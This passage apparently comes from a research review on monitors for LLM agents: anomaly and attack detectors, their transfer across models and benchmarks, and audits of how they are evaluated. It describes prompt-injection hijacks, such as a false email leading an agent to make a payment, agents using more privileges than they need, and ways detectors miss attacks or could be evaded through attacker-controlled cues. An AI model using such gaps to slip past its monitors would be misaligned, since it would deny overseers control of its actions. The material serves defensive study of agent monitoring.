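The gap may arise partly because the datasets are easy to recognise. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, and many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of these reveals whether the prompt is malicious. But a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Disabling the 14 shortcuts that Fomin had identified in one model barely changed the score, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

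The average also hides large differences between datasets. On a set of prompt injections in tool results, the classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks when it used one language model's activations and none when it used another's. Fomin adds that this test measures performance on unfamiliar data, not resistance to an attacker who tries to evade the classifier.

A monitor can score poorly on a new dataset for different reasons. Suppose a monitor trained on AgentDrift has an AUROC of 0.5 on AgentDojo. It may have learned something that is true only of AgentDrift, or it may read the wrong evidence for AgentDojo, in which case no amount of training would have helped. To distinguish these explanations, Abbasi and colleagues trained the same kinds of detector on part of AgentDojo and tested them on the rest, with no user task in both parts. If a detector does well in this control, the evidence was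 available and the training on AgentDrift failed to carry over.

The word-frequency classifier had an AUROC of 0.520 on AgentDojo when trained on AgentDrift and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so the low score was due to poor transfer. A detector that used ten behavioural features, such as the number of steps and the variety of tools, scored 0.482 and 0.741 under the same two conditions. Abbasi and colleagues had required 0.80 for reasonable performance, so they concluded that these features were weak on AgentDojo even when the detector was trained on it.

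The word-frequency classifier probably did so well on AgentDojo in the control because it learned the fixed attack strings. Its score therefore shows that AgentDojo's labels are easy to predict, but not that the classifier can recognise a hijacked agent. The control also doesn't show why transfer failed, because the two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and labels, and in whether an agent really ran. Finding the cause would require pairs of benchmarks that differ in only one of these ways.

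### What evaluations usually leave out

Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents. In test sets with both good and bad runs, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Eight evaluations tested the detector under some change, such as new tasks or a new prompt style, and the other three tested none. Six had no test on a second benchmark or source, and the other five had only a partial one, for example with attacks from the new source but no good runs. No evaluation used a test set in which every tool was new to the detector, and the audit does not list an unseen framework among the changes. Only one evaluation considered attackers who adapt to the detector.

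Abbasi and colleagues found the papers through targeted searches up to September 2026, not a systematic review. They had no registered protocol and say they may have missed relevant work. The audit is good evidence that weak tests are common in this literature, but its counts are not estimates for the whole field.

Their paper, a preprint that nobody has yet replicated, ends with seven recommendations:

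1. Report AUROC together with precision at a fixed threshold and average precision, for stated attack rates such as 1% to 10%. AUROC alone can hide the fact that most alarms will be false when attacks are rare.
2. Describe the good runs behind every precision figure, and give the false-positive rate for each kind of good run and the recall for each pattern of attack. Detectors often flag harmless runs that look suspicious more than ordinary ones, so a different mix of good runs gives a different precision.
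3. Report tool coverage for every split, and include a split with many new tools. A test with only familiar tools can't reveal that a detector depends on them.
4. Choose thresholds without using the test data, and report how they perform on each test set. An operator won't have labelled runs from the future, and a threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another. If the detector may meet new tools, hide some tool names at random during training so that it learns to handle unknown ones.
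5. Include a simple classifier that reads only the text, and alter any cue that an attacker controls, such as the length of tool results. The classifier shows how far wording alone separates good runs from bad ones, and altering the cues shows whether an attacker could evade the detector by changing them.
6. Accompany every test on a new benchmark with a control trained on that benchmark, and explain how unsuccessful attacks are labelled. Without the control, a failed transfer has no clear meaning. The labels matter because several detectors trained on AgentDrift scored noticeably better on AgentDojo when unsuccessful attacks counted as good runs.
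7. Test released monitors that need no training in the same way, using the decision rule that comes with them. A monitor can rank runs well and still have a rule that produces mostly false alarms.

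## Can a monitor that has seen only normal runs detect failures in any deployment?

A one-class monitor learns only from normal runs and flags whatever departs from them. It is an obvious candidate for a generic monitor because it assumes no particular threat, and nobody has to list the possible failures or collect examples of them. But Sommer and Paxson's objection to anomaly detection applies here too, because a new kind of normal run also departs from the old ones. In the most detailed test so far, a one-class monitor caught some failures well when it had learned from normal runs in the same deployment, but it did little better than chance when moved to an agent with a different language model.

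### From a surprising step to an alarm

Dubey designed this monitor to score each step as it happens. Software converts the step into a list of numbers called the telemetry vector. The basic version has 43 numbers in three groups, or channels. Thirty-two describe the text of the step, four describe how uncertain the language model was about its words, and seven describe the action, including its type, how long it took and whether it returned an error. A fixed formula produces the text numbers by sorting every sequence of three characters into one of 32 slots. This is fast and needs no language model, but it captures how the text is spelled rather than what it means.

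The monitor then predicts the next vector. For each channel it uses an echo state network, a neural network whose internal connections are random and never change. The network keeps a fading memory of the run and updates it at every step:

*hₜ* = (1 − *α*) *hₜ₋₁* + *α* tanh(*W hₜ₋₁* + *V xₜ*).

Here *xₜ* is the channel's current vector, *hₜ* is the memory, *W* and *V* are the fixed random connections, and *α* controls how quickly new steps replace old ones. The prediction is a weighted sum of the memory, the current vector and a constant:

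*x̂ₜ₊₁* = *A* [*hₜ*; *xₜ*; 1].

Only the weights *A* are learned from data. A form of linear regression fits them to healthy runs in 1.7 seconds, while a recurrent network that also had to learn its connections took 68 seconds. For the bookkeeper's agent, the weights might capture that a short report usually follows a successful payment.

When the next step arrives, the monitor subtracts each feature's predicted value from its actual value and divides by the usual size of the error on healthy runs. If predictions of a feature usually miss by 20 and this one misses by 60, the normalised error is 3. The monitor calculates the surprise at that step by squaring the normalised errors, taking the largest in the channel, and averaging the result over several networks with different random connections.

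Healthy agents also do odd things now and then, so one surprising step may mean nothing. The monitor therefore adds up surprise over time with a method from industrial quality control called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Let *zₜ* be the surprise at step *t*, rescaled against healthy runs, and let *a* be an allowance for ordinary variation. The running sum is

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *zₜ* − *a*), with *S₀* = 0.

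The sum can't fall below zero, so a long uneventful stretch doesn't build up credit that would hide a later failure. Suppose the allowance is 0.5 and the bookkeeper's agent produces these surprises:

| Step | Surprise | Calculation | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 1.5 |

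With a threshold of 1.4, the monitor raises an alarm at step 4. A monitor that compared each step with the threshold separately would raise no alarm, because no single surprise reaches 1.4.

Dubey keeps a separate sum for each channel and uses the highest, because averaging all 43 channels would hide a change in the four uncertainty numbers. In simulated runs, keeping the sums separate contributed more to the monitor's advantage than the echo state network did. The threshold also comes from healthy runs. The engineer sets some aside, notes the highest sum each one reaches, and chooses a threshold that only a small share of them exceed. With 100 such runs and an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold would sit just below the five highest sums.

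For comparison, Dubey used a much simpler detector based on Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far a step lies from the average healthy step, allowing for how much each feature usually varies and which features vary together. For example, if long outputs usually take longer, a slow step may be ordinary with a long output but unusual with a one-word output. The detector scores each step separately, so it treats the fourth time-out in a row the same as the first.

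### Behaviour is easier to catch than content

Dubey's 2,823 runs form 25 datasets. The agents ran in LangGraph, AutoGen or a loop written for the project, on two sizes of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models are small or older, so the results may not hold for current agents.

Dubey says in the introduction that 770 of these runs used real tools, but in the results that all 2,823 did. The lower figure is probably right, because Dubey also lists mock-tool tasks among the limitations. If so, most of the evidence comes from mock tools, which are likely to behave more regularly than a bank's server.

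In most tests Dubey caused the failures deliberately, which made it possible to record when each one began. The main monitor's recall depended heavily on the kind of failure:

| Injected failure | Recall across datasets |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Cascade of tool errors | 17–100%; at least 55% on seven of nine datasets |
| Goal drift | 66–86% on four of five datasets |
| Malformed data | 5–50% |
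| Wrong document | 0–20% |

Loops and tool errors are relatively easy to catch because they change the features that the monitor measures. When the payment tool times out four times, the error marker changes, the delay is longer than usual, and another payment call appears where a report would normally come. It is harder to catch a mailbox search that returns an invoice from the wrong supplier, because the agent reads it, pays it and reports the payment in the usual order and at the usual speed. The text numbers differ from those of the last invoice, but this happens with every new invoice, so the difference doesn't indicate a failure.

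The figures for goal drift come from abrupt changes of goal. Every monitor that relied on surprise at individual steps missed slow drift, even though CUSUM is designed to detect small, persistent changes. CUSUM accumulates only surprise above an allowance, and surprise can stay below that level if each step follows naturally from the one before.

No single detector was best in every deployment. Of 1,002 runs with injected failures, the echo state network and the Mahalanobis detector caught the same 372. The network alone caught another 273, the Mahalanobis detector alone caught 57, and both missed the other 300. Dubey combined the two and raised the average AUROC to 0.826, from 0.802 for the network and 0.807 for a variant of the Mahalanobis detector. On seven of eight datasets, though, the combination did no better than the better of the two. It also needs labelled failures to learn how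 to weigh the two scores, so it no longer learns from normal runs alone.

To catch bad content, Dubey added nine features that compare a tool's result with the agent's request. They include how much the result differs from the query, whether the two share any words, whether structured data is correctly formatted, and whether the text contains unusual characters. If the agent searches for "Harlow Print" and receives a page about the weather, the lack of shared words immediately signals a problem, whatever the agent does next.

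This content-grounding channel caught 96 more of the 313 runs with content failures, without missing any that the monitor had caught before. It worked particularly well on malformed data, where recall rose from 14% for the network alone to 90%. It also raised the detection of behavioural failures from 74% to 79%. But it can't detect a plausible wrong value. If the invoice tool returns £840 instead of £480, the result is relevant and well formed, and only an outside record would reveal the mistake.

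This weakness matters because failures with no outward sign seem to be common. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of systems in which several agents work together, classed 75% of failures as silent errors, meaning that the run finished without an error signal and gave a plausible but unusable answer.

### How much of the range of failures has anyone tested?

The five classes in the table leave out many of the ways agents fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a widely used list of 14 failure modes based on six experts' annotations of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. The modes fall into three groups: poor specification of the task or of the agents' roles, misalignment between agents, and problems with checking or ending the work.

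Looping corresponds roughly to MAST's "step repetition", which accounts for 15.7% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded, and goal drift to "task derailment", which accounts for 7.4%. Dubey's tests of these two classes cover modes that make up about 23% of the failures in MAST. The tool-error and content classes have no close counterpart there, because MAST covers mistakes by agents more than faults in tools. Another 23.5% are failures in checking work or ending tasks, none of which Dubey injected. These percentages are only a rough guide, because they include misalignment between agents, which can't occur with a single agent.

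Dubey acknowledges that the injected failures are a narrow selection, chosen because software can verify them. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes another monitor for multi-agent systems, has a similar gap. It maps its test failures onto MAST and finds that most fall into the first two groups and few involve verification.

The omission may make one-class monitors look better than they are. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both successful and failed runs of agents that investigate technical incidents. With Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition occurred in more than half of the successful runs and more than half of the failed ones, so it was weak evidence of failure. Incorrect verification, where an agent checks its work and reaches the wrong conclusion, was much stronger evidence, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. To detect it, a monitor must recognise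 that the check was wrong, which the order and timing of the steps may not show.

Dubey's monitors were much worse at detecting naturally occurring failures than injected ones. Dubey ran an agent 30 times without injecting any failures, at a high temperature, which makes a language model's choice of words more random. Eleven runs failed. In seven the agent stopped without giving an answer, in three it invented a count, and in one it mixed up retrieved information. The monitors caught only one of the three invented counts, and their AUROC on the whole set was between 0.31 and 0.42, which means that they tended to rate failed runs as more normal than healthy ones.

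The seven silent stops probably explain much of this result. A run that ends early gives the monitor fewer steps over which to accumulate surprise, so its surprise score can be unusually low. A five-line check for a missing answer caught all seven. Eleven failures are also far too few for a reliable estimate. Dubey then planned a larger test of invented results and fixed the analysis in advance, but 55 runs produced only two of the ten candidates the plan required. The deliberate failures therefore show how the monitor responds to a known fault, but not what share of ordinary failures it would catch.

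### Moving the monitor to another deployment

To test whether the monitor could transfer between language models, Dubey fitted it to healthy runs of an agent using Qwen 2.5 7B, then applied it to an agent using Llama 3.1 8B with matching tasks, tools and injected failures. It flagged 75% of the healthy Llama runs, and its AUROC was 0.527. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. The Llama failures were therefore detectable, but the baseline fitted to Qwen did not match Llama's normal behaviour.

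| Agent watched | Source of healthy runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.527 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.885 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | about chance |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 |

CUSUM can turn a small difference between models into a false alarm. Suppose the average surprise on a healthy Qwen run is 0.3, the allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 1.4, so the sum stays near zero. If a Llama agent writes slightly longer messages and its average surprise is 0.7, the sum grows by 0.2 at every step and passes the threshold at the eighth step, even though nothing is wrong. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but with an AUROC of 0.527, no threshold could separate good runs from bad ones well.

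Recalibrating the monitor on the smaller Qwen model's own healthy runs still left it close to chance, so it is hard to tell whether moving it from the larger model made it worse. The Gemini result shows that the method can work on a commercial model if healthy runs from that model are available.

Refitting the monitor takes less than two seconds of computing, but collecting the healthy runs it needs takes longer. Dubey requires at least 15 and finds that they must match the working agent in temperature, tools and response times. Even when fitted on runs at the matching temperature, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs in the experiment on natural failures. Someone must also confirm that the runs used for fitting are healthy, or the monitor will learn to treat existing failures as normal. An operator who changes the language model or adds a tool may have to do all this again.

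Training on labelled failures might make a monitor easier to use in new deployments. *OpenClawBench* (2026) describes a detector trained on normal and anomalous runs from five agent models and tested on a sixth. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.767 on the new model, compared with 0.793 when the training data included all six. However, language models produced the labels, the detector was trained only once for each result, and the sixth model used the same family of simulated tools as the others. Comparing this detector with Dubey's monitor also doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because Dubey's monitor learned from one model and this detector from five.

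Dubey also applied the monitor to two benchmarks built by other researchers. The larger one, AFTraj-2K, from *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), contains about 2,300 runs of multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and general tasks. In some failed runs, the researchers inserted an error and let the system continue. In others the failure arose naturally, and several language-model judges located the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction could have saved the run. The researchers removed any good run that had an invalid tool call or a step that strayed from its goal. Working agents often recover from such mistakes, so AFTraj-2K may understate the false alarms a monitor would raise in practice.

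On the 1,882 runs with at least four steps, Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures with false alarms limited to 5%. Random alarms on 5% of all runs would have caught about as many. The monitor usually scored failures higher than healthy runs, but few failures scored higher than the most unusual healthy runs. Dubey attributes this largely to runs that ended soon after the error, which left little time for surprise to build up.

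ATBench pairs safe traces with unsafe ones and includes attacks, while most of Dubey's other tests cover only failures. On ATBench, the monitor's AUROC was 0.779 and its recall was 31.1%. As before, it detected problems in the agent's behaviour better than problems in content. Recall was 51% when the agent used more privileges than it needed and 3.8% when it gave inaccurate information.

Dubey describes the AFTraj-2K result as evidence that the ranking transfers without adjustment. This claim is hard to reconcile with the near-chance result between Qwen and Llama, and Dubey does not say clearly which healthy runs defined normal behavior on the two benchmarks. If those runs came from the benchmarks themselves, the results show that the method can be refitted to other people's agents, but not that an already fitted monitor works on them without refitting.

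### Two other designs

Dubey's monitor models the agent's next step, while *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) models whether a whole plan suits its task. One part of the network converts the task into a vector, and another reads the steps in order and compresses them into a second vector. Training brings the vectors of a task and its own plan together and pushes the vectors of other plans away. A decoder also rebuilds the steps from the second vector, which is harder if their order or content is unusual. A plan gets a high anomaly score if it doesn't fit the task or the decoder rebuilds it badly.

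Advani trained the network on 5,752 good plans from two datasets, one written as short instructions and the other as structured tool calls. To make anomalies, Advani used GPT-5 to insert one to three wrong steps into good plans, such as closing a music app in the middle of a music task. The F1 score was 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on the other. It fell from 0.96 on plans with two to five steps to 0.87 on plans with 11 or more. Advani attributes the drop to the fixed size of the compressed vector.

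The network learned only from good plans, but Advani set its alarm threshold using a validation set with anomalies that GPT-5 had generated in the same way as those in the test. This makes the test easier than a real deployment, where nobody knows in advance what the failures will look like. In both of Advani's published examples, the inserted steps also made the bad plan longer than the original, so the network may have detected some bad plans by their length.

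Advani tested the monitor on outside data, using 3,802 attacked runs from RAS-Eval and 184 failed runs from Who&When, a collection of logs from multi-agent systems. It detected 86% of the attacked runs and 92% of the failed runs. The test contained no normal runs, so the false-positive rate is unknown. If the monitor treated every unfamiliar format as an anomaly, it could reach the same recall while also flagging most normal runs.

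*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim. It converts each run into a graph whose nodes are steps and whose arrows show the order of steps, the flow of data and handoffs between agents. One neural network summarises the steps, using labels such as the agent's role, the tool and whether the call succeeded. Another summarises how the steps connect. The combined summary is a point in a space where similar runs lie close together.

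Normal runs can differ greatly from one another, so Skynet groups them into 150 clusters. The anomaly score of a new run is the squared distance to the nearest cluster centre:

*score* = min over *k* of ‖*z* − *cₖ*‖²,

where *z* is the point for the new run and *cₖ* is the centre of cluster *k*. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues replaced the 150 centres with one, recall fell from 95% to 66% at the same false-positive rate. This is good evidence that a single picture of normality is too crude. It also suggests how a move could fail, because a new deployment may have normal patterns that lie far from all 150 centres.

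Skynet is trained on artificial attacks and failures, but no real ones. The researchers alter normal graphs so that an agent acts outside its role, a step takes data from the wrong source, a handover remains incomplete, or a retry goes on too long. The networks learn to separate these altered graphs from the originals. The researchers chose these four alterations because known attacks and failures often have the same effects, so the monitor depends more on particular threats than training only on normal runs would suggest.

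Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained Skynet on 4,494 normal runs. It flagged only five (0.89%) of 562 other normal runs from the same source, and it caught all 111 bad runs from Agent-SafetyBench, all 200 from AgentErrorBench and 82.7% of the 497 unsafe traces from ATBench. AgentErrorBench's 17 categories, which include poor plans, ignored constraints, invented facts and memory errors, cover a much wider range than Dubey's injected failures. Taken at face value, these results come close to what a generic monitor should do.

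The test has a serious flaw, however, because all the normal runs come from one collection, ETO, and all the bad runs come from other datasets. A program that only recognised ETO's format or style would flag every bad run and hardly any normal ones. Skynet's perfect recall on invented facts also suggests it may be doing this, because it reads labels for the steps and not their text, and an invented fact need not change any of those labels. Guardian, another detector in the comparison, also caught every bad run in Agent-SafetyBench and AgentErrorBench, with a false-positive rate of 0.18%, but only 18% of those in ATBench. The bad runs in the first two datasets may have been easy to tell from ETO.

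Some evidence suggests that Skynet was detecting more than a change of dataset. AgentErrorBench shares two task environments with ETO, a simulated household and an online shop, so its runs were not entirely new. Skynet's recall on ATBench also varied with the source of the risk. It caught all the traces with malicious tools but only 74% of those with prompt injection through material the agent reads. This variation would be surprising if Skynet recognised only the dataset. Still, the published results can't show how much of the recall comes from detecting bad behaviour.

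The three designs differ most in what their results reveal about false alarms after a move:

| | Dubey | Advani | Zhang, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares | Each step with a prediction | A plan with its task and its reconstruction | A run's graph with 150 normal patterns |
| Sets the threshold on | Healthy runs | Good plans and artificial anomalies | Healthy runs |
| False positives on the original source | About 5% by design | Not stated; precision was 90–95% | 0.89% |
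| False positives after a move | 75% with another language model | Not measured | Not measured |

Zhang, Yu and colleagues expect a trained Skynet to work on other agent systems once someone writes an adapter for those systems' records, but they report no test on normal runs from another system. They could have used the 503 safe traces in ATBench, which they left out. If Skynet also flagged most of those, its 82.7% recall on the unsafe traces would show only that ATBench looks different from ETO.

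## Do detectors trained on labelled attacks work on new tools and benchmarks?

A supervised detector learns from normal runs and from runs labelled as attacked, so it may be better than a one-class monitor at separating attacks from work that is merely unusual. But it may instead learn patterns specific to one tool set or dataset. In the most direct test so far, every detector trained on one benchmark performed at chance level on another, although a different system has since done better.

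### What the detectors read

Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on the same traces but gave each a different kind of input. The table shows what each would record when the bookkeeper's agent reads the false email and pays £4,800.

| Detector | What it records |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | Ten numbers, such as two calls, two different tools and the length of the longest result |
| Combined | The same ten numbers, plus a count for each tool: one search, one payment |
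| Sequence | The same ten numbers, plus the order of the tools: search, then payment |
| Step embeddings | The meaning of each step's text, including the sum, the account number and the email |
| Word frequencies | The words and word pairs in the whole trace |

The tool counts and order would be the same for a proper payment, and the ten behavioural numbers might differ only because the false email is longer. Detectors that use only these inputs would probably miss this attack. They are more likely to catch an attack whose goal takes extra steps, such as adding a new payee first.

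An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *DriftNet* (Pinjari, 2026) introduced the step-embedding design, which classifies the whole run and labels each step as harmless, an injection, hijacked or a failed injection. On AgentDrift's unseen tasks, it had an F1 score of 0.983, found the exact injection step in 98.7% of attacked runs, and raised no alarm on 218 runs in which the agent resisted. But those tasks use familiar tools, and one language model wrote all the traces. Pinjari has not released the code, so Abbasi and colleagues built their own version, which scored 0.973 in a slightly different test. Their results below are for that version.

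### Content matters more than architecture

Zavrak converts each finished run into a graph in which every tool call is a node. Links join consecutive calls, as well as calls where text from one call's response reappears in the arguments of a later one. If the agent reads a false invoice in an email and copies its account number into a payment, the graph can record that the number came from the email. But the text matching covers only the beginning of each response, so it would miss an account number at the end of the invoice.

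A graph neural network then updates each node by combining its features with those of its neighbours, and classifies the run from the average and maximum of each feature across all the nodes. To test whether the graph helps, Zavrak also trained models that use only the averages and maxima of the embeddings. These don't record the order of the calls or the links between them.

| Input | Model | AUROC on unseen RAS-Eval tasks |
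|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Graph network | 0.640 |
| Content | Graph network | 0.917 |
| Content | Neural network without the graph | 0.896 |
| Content | Logistic regression without the graph | 0.917 |
| Content | Tree ensemble without the graph | 0.975 |

The best tree ensemble, a model that combines many decision trees, caught 92.7% of attacked runs with a false-positive rate of 7.1%. Simple models without the graph did as well as the graph network or better, so most of the useful evidence must be in the text. Zavrak concludes that scores from metadata stay near 0.64 whatever the architecture. However, the published metadata results cover only graph networks, so a tree ensemble might do better with the same metadata.

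The metadata version does badly here because attacks in RAS-Eval mostly change what a call contains, not which tool the agent calls. Even the content version has trouble when the change is small, because replacing one file path or account number with another barely changes the embedding. In one test, the graph network caught 87% of runs where the attacker had altered both the arguments and the responses, but only 37% of the 57 runs with altered arguments alone.

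Zavrak also trained and tested the models on ATBench, where the best AUROC was 0.784, with 61% recall and a false-positive rate of 21%. ATBench has 2,084 tools in about 1,000 short traces, so most of the tools in the test set probably did not appear in the training set. The result suggests that content helps somewhat with unfamiliar tools, but less than the RAS-Eval figures imply. Zavrak did not train a detector on one benchmark and test it on the other.

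### What happens as tools become unfamiliar

To measure the effect of new tools, Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on AgentDrift and then hid a growing share of the tool names in the test runs. Everything else in the runs stayed the same, so any change in accuracy came from hiding the names.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False positives, all known | False positives, none known |
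|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

The ranking of the three detectors reverses completely between tests where every tool is known and tests where none are. The sequence detector goes from best to worst, while the behavioural detector's performance doesn't drop because it doesn't use tool names. The change is gradual. At 48% coverage, when about half the calls went to new tools, the combined detector had already lost its advantage over the behavioural detector, with an AUROC of 0.825, about the same as the behavioural detector's.

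The reversal happens because unknown tools produce inputs that never occurred in training. The combined detector is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The sum, called a logit, rises with the estimated probability of an attack. It has a part for tools and a part for behaviour:

*g* = *w*ₜ · *z*ₜ + *w*ᵦ · *z*ᵦ + *b*.

Here *z*ₜ holds the tool counts and *z*ᵦ the behavioural features, both rescaled against the training data. Their weights are *w*ₜ and *w*ᵦ, and *b* is a constant. If a run contains no known tool, all its tool counts are zero. The tool part is therefore the same for all such runs, and their order depends only on *w*ᵦ.

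Those behavioural weights were trained to work alongside the tool counts, and they do worse alone. Suppose most attacked runs in the training data include a bank transfer. The combined detector may put a large weight on the transfer tool's name and a small one on the number of actions that change something. If the bank renames the tool, the large weight no longer applies, and the small one can't make up for it.

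The fixed tool part also raises every score, whether the run is good or bad. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, it raised the logit by 1.65 to 1.90 compared with an average training run, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by about five to seven.

In the sequence detector, a neural network reads the tools in order, and one placeholder stands for any unfamiliar tool. No training run contained the placeholder, so the network never learned to interpret it. When Abbasi and colleagues tested the detector on a new domain, its tool input raised the average logit of good runs by about 6.5 relative to good training runs, compared with 0.5 on familiar tools.

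Dropout largely fixes this. During training, Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool name with the placeholder 20% of the time, so the sequence detector learned to work with missing names. Its AUROC with no known tools rose from 0.674 to 0.794, which is still below the behavioural detector's 0.830, so reading tool names gave no advantage when all the tools were unfamiliar. Its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage, and it performed no worse on familiar tools. For the combined detector, they added a copy of the training data with all the tool counts set to zero. It then ranked runs in new domains almost exactly as the behavioural detector did.

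Holding out a whole domain, with all its tools, gave similar results. The combined detector ranked runs less well than the behavioural one in all five domains, and the sequence detector's AUROC fell to between 0.639 and 0.736. Detectors that read text did much better, at 0.904 to 0.959 for step embeddings and 0.980 to 0.996 for word frequencies, although the language model that wrote the traces used similar wording in every domain. Part of the remaining behavioural signal also depended on a cue that an attacker can set.

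It is uncertain how far the reversal applies outside AgentDrift, because AgentDrift's domains have no tools in common, whereas real deployments would usually share some. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one group of AgentDojo tasks at a time, the combined detector did not consistently score below the behavioural one. They also had not predicted that the sequence detector would score below the combined one, and they describe that finding as exploratory.

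### Why thresholds fail separately

A detector can rank runs well in a new domain and still have a useless threshold. If every score rises by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, but the detector flags many more runs, including good ones.

The step-embedding detector shows that this can happen even without untrained inputs, since it reads a new tool's name as ordinary text. In the medical, coding and web domains, good runs scored between 5.2 and 7.4 logits higher than good runs in training, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%. In banking and email, the threshold was too high, and recall fell to 35% and 62%, from about 80% on familiar domains. An operator could not have corrected the threshold in advance, because it needed to go up in some domains and down in others. The behavioural detector was the most stable, and its threshold still worked in four of the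 five domains.

Abbasi and colleagues then tried to reset thresholds without labels. They took 200 runs from the new domain and set the threshold so that the detector flagged the same share of runs as before. For example, if a detector used to flag 20% of runs, the new threshold would be the 40th-highest score among the 200.

Resetting the threshold lowered the combined detector's false-positive rate in the new domains from between 50% and 72% to an average of between 22% and 31%. But the sequence detector's recall fell to between 12% and 27%. That analysis assumed that 2% of runs were attacked, and the researchers added it after seeing related results. Resetting a threshold changes the number of alarms but not how the detector ranks runs, so a detector that ranks runs badly can raise a tolerable number of alarms and still miss most attacks.

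### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

To test detectors on a new benchmark, which changes more than the tools, Abbasi and colleagues trained all five on AgentDrift and ran them on recorded AgentDojo runs. They compared the results with those of the same designs trained on other AgentDojo tasks.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
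| Behavioural | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift was measurably better than chance. At the threshold from its training data, the combined detector flagged 22.4% of good runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so its alarms did not help tell them apart. The AgentDojo runs did contain usable evidence, as the right-hand column shows, and a prompted monitor trained on neither benchmark also ranked them well.

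Unfamiliar tools can explain only part of the failure. Tool coverage was 7.5%, since only seven of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift. But the behavioural detector doesn't use tool names, and its performance also fell to chance. So did that of the step-embedding detector, which had worked well on new tools inside AgentDrift. Both detectors must have learned patterns that hold in AgentDrift but not in AgentDojo.

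The right-hand column may overstate the detectors' performance, because the test runs had new user tasks but could share an attacker's goal with the training runs. When Abbasi and colleagues also made sure that no attacker's goal appeared in both training and test runs, the behavioural, combined and sequence detectors scored only 0.645 to 0.719. These detectors had apparently learned to recognise particular goals, such as sending money to a given kind of account, more than hijacking in general.

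The transfer result is clear, but it comes from one pair of benchmarks tested in one direction, and one of them, AgentDrift, is synthetic. The AgentDojo sample had only 392 good runs, and GPT-4o produced 81% of the hijacked runs. The combined detector still failed after adjusting for the mix of models. A detector trained on recorded runs, or on several benchmarks, might transfer better.

### Does any trained detector transfer better?

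*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for a monitor trained on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder, and later create a public link to it.

DreamGuard scores each action before the agent takes it. A language model with fixed weights converts the task, the latest tool result and the proposed action into numbers. A recurrent network combines these with its memory of the run and predicts the state that would follow the action. DreamGuard uses this prediction to estimate the risk that the action is harmful now and the risk that the run is heading towards harm.

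Training for the second estimate uses graded labels. The harmful step and the step just before it get a label of 1, the step two before the harmful one gets about 0.51, and the step three before gets about 0.26. Earlier steps get 0. DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate risk is high enough, and holds it if the combined evidence from recent steps is strong enough. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using safe runs from SafetyDrift and kept them unchanged on three other benchmarks.

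| Benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift, new runs | 96.3% | 3.7% | 96.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 74.9% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 82.1% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 82.9% |

These results count against the most pessimistic reading, that a detector trained on one benchmark learns nothing of use elsewhere. On AgentDojo, DreamGuard flagged bad runs 2.6 times as often as good ones. Lin and colleagues do not report AUROC, but treating each alarm as a simple yes-or-no score gives

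(1 + 0.769 − 0.294) / 2 ≈ 0.74,

well above the 0.47 to 0.52 of the detectors trained on AgentDrift.

The threshold transferred less well. The false-positive rate on AgentDojo was about eight times the rate on SafetyDrift, though the SafetyDrift figure is uncertain. All the published recall and false-positive rates for SafetyDrift are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test set had only 27 safe runs, so 3.7% would be a single false alarm. F1 can also obscure a high false-positive rate. On ASSE-Security, a version of DreamGuard without the recurrent network flagged every unsafe run and 74% of the safe ones, and its F1 was still 74.7%.

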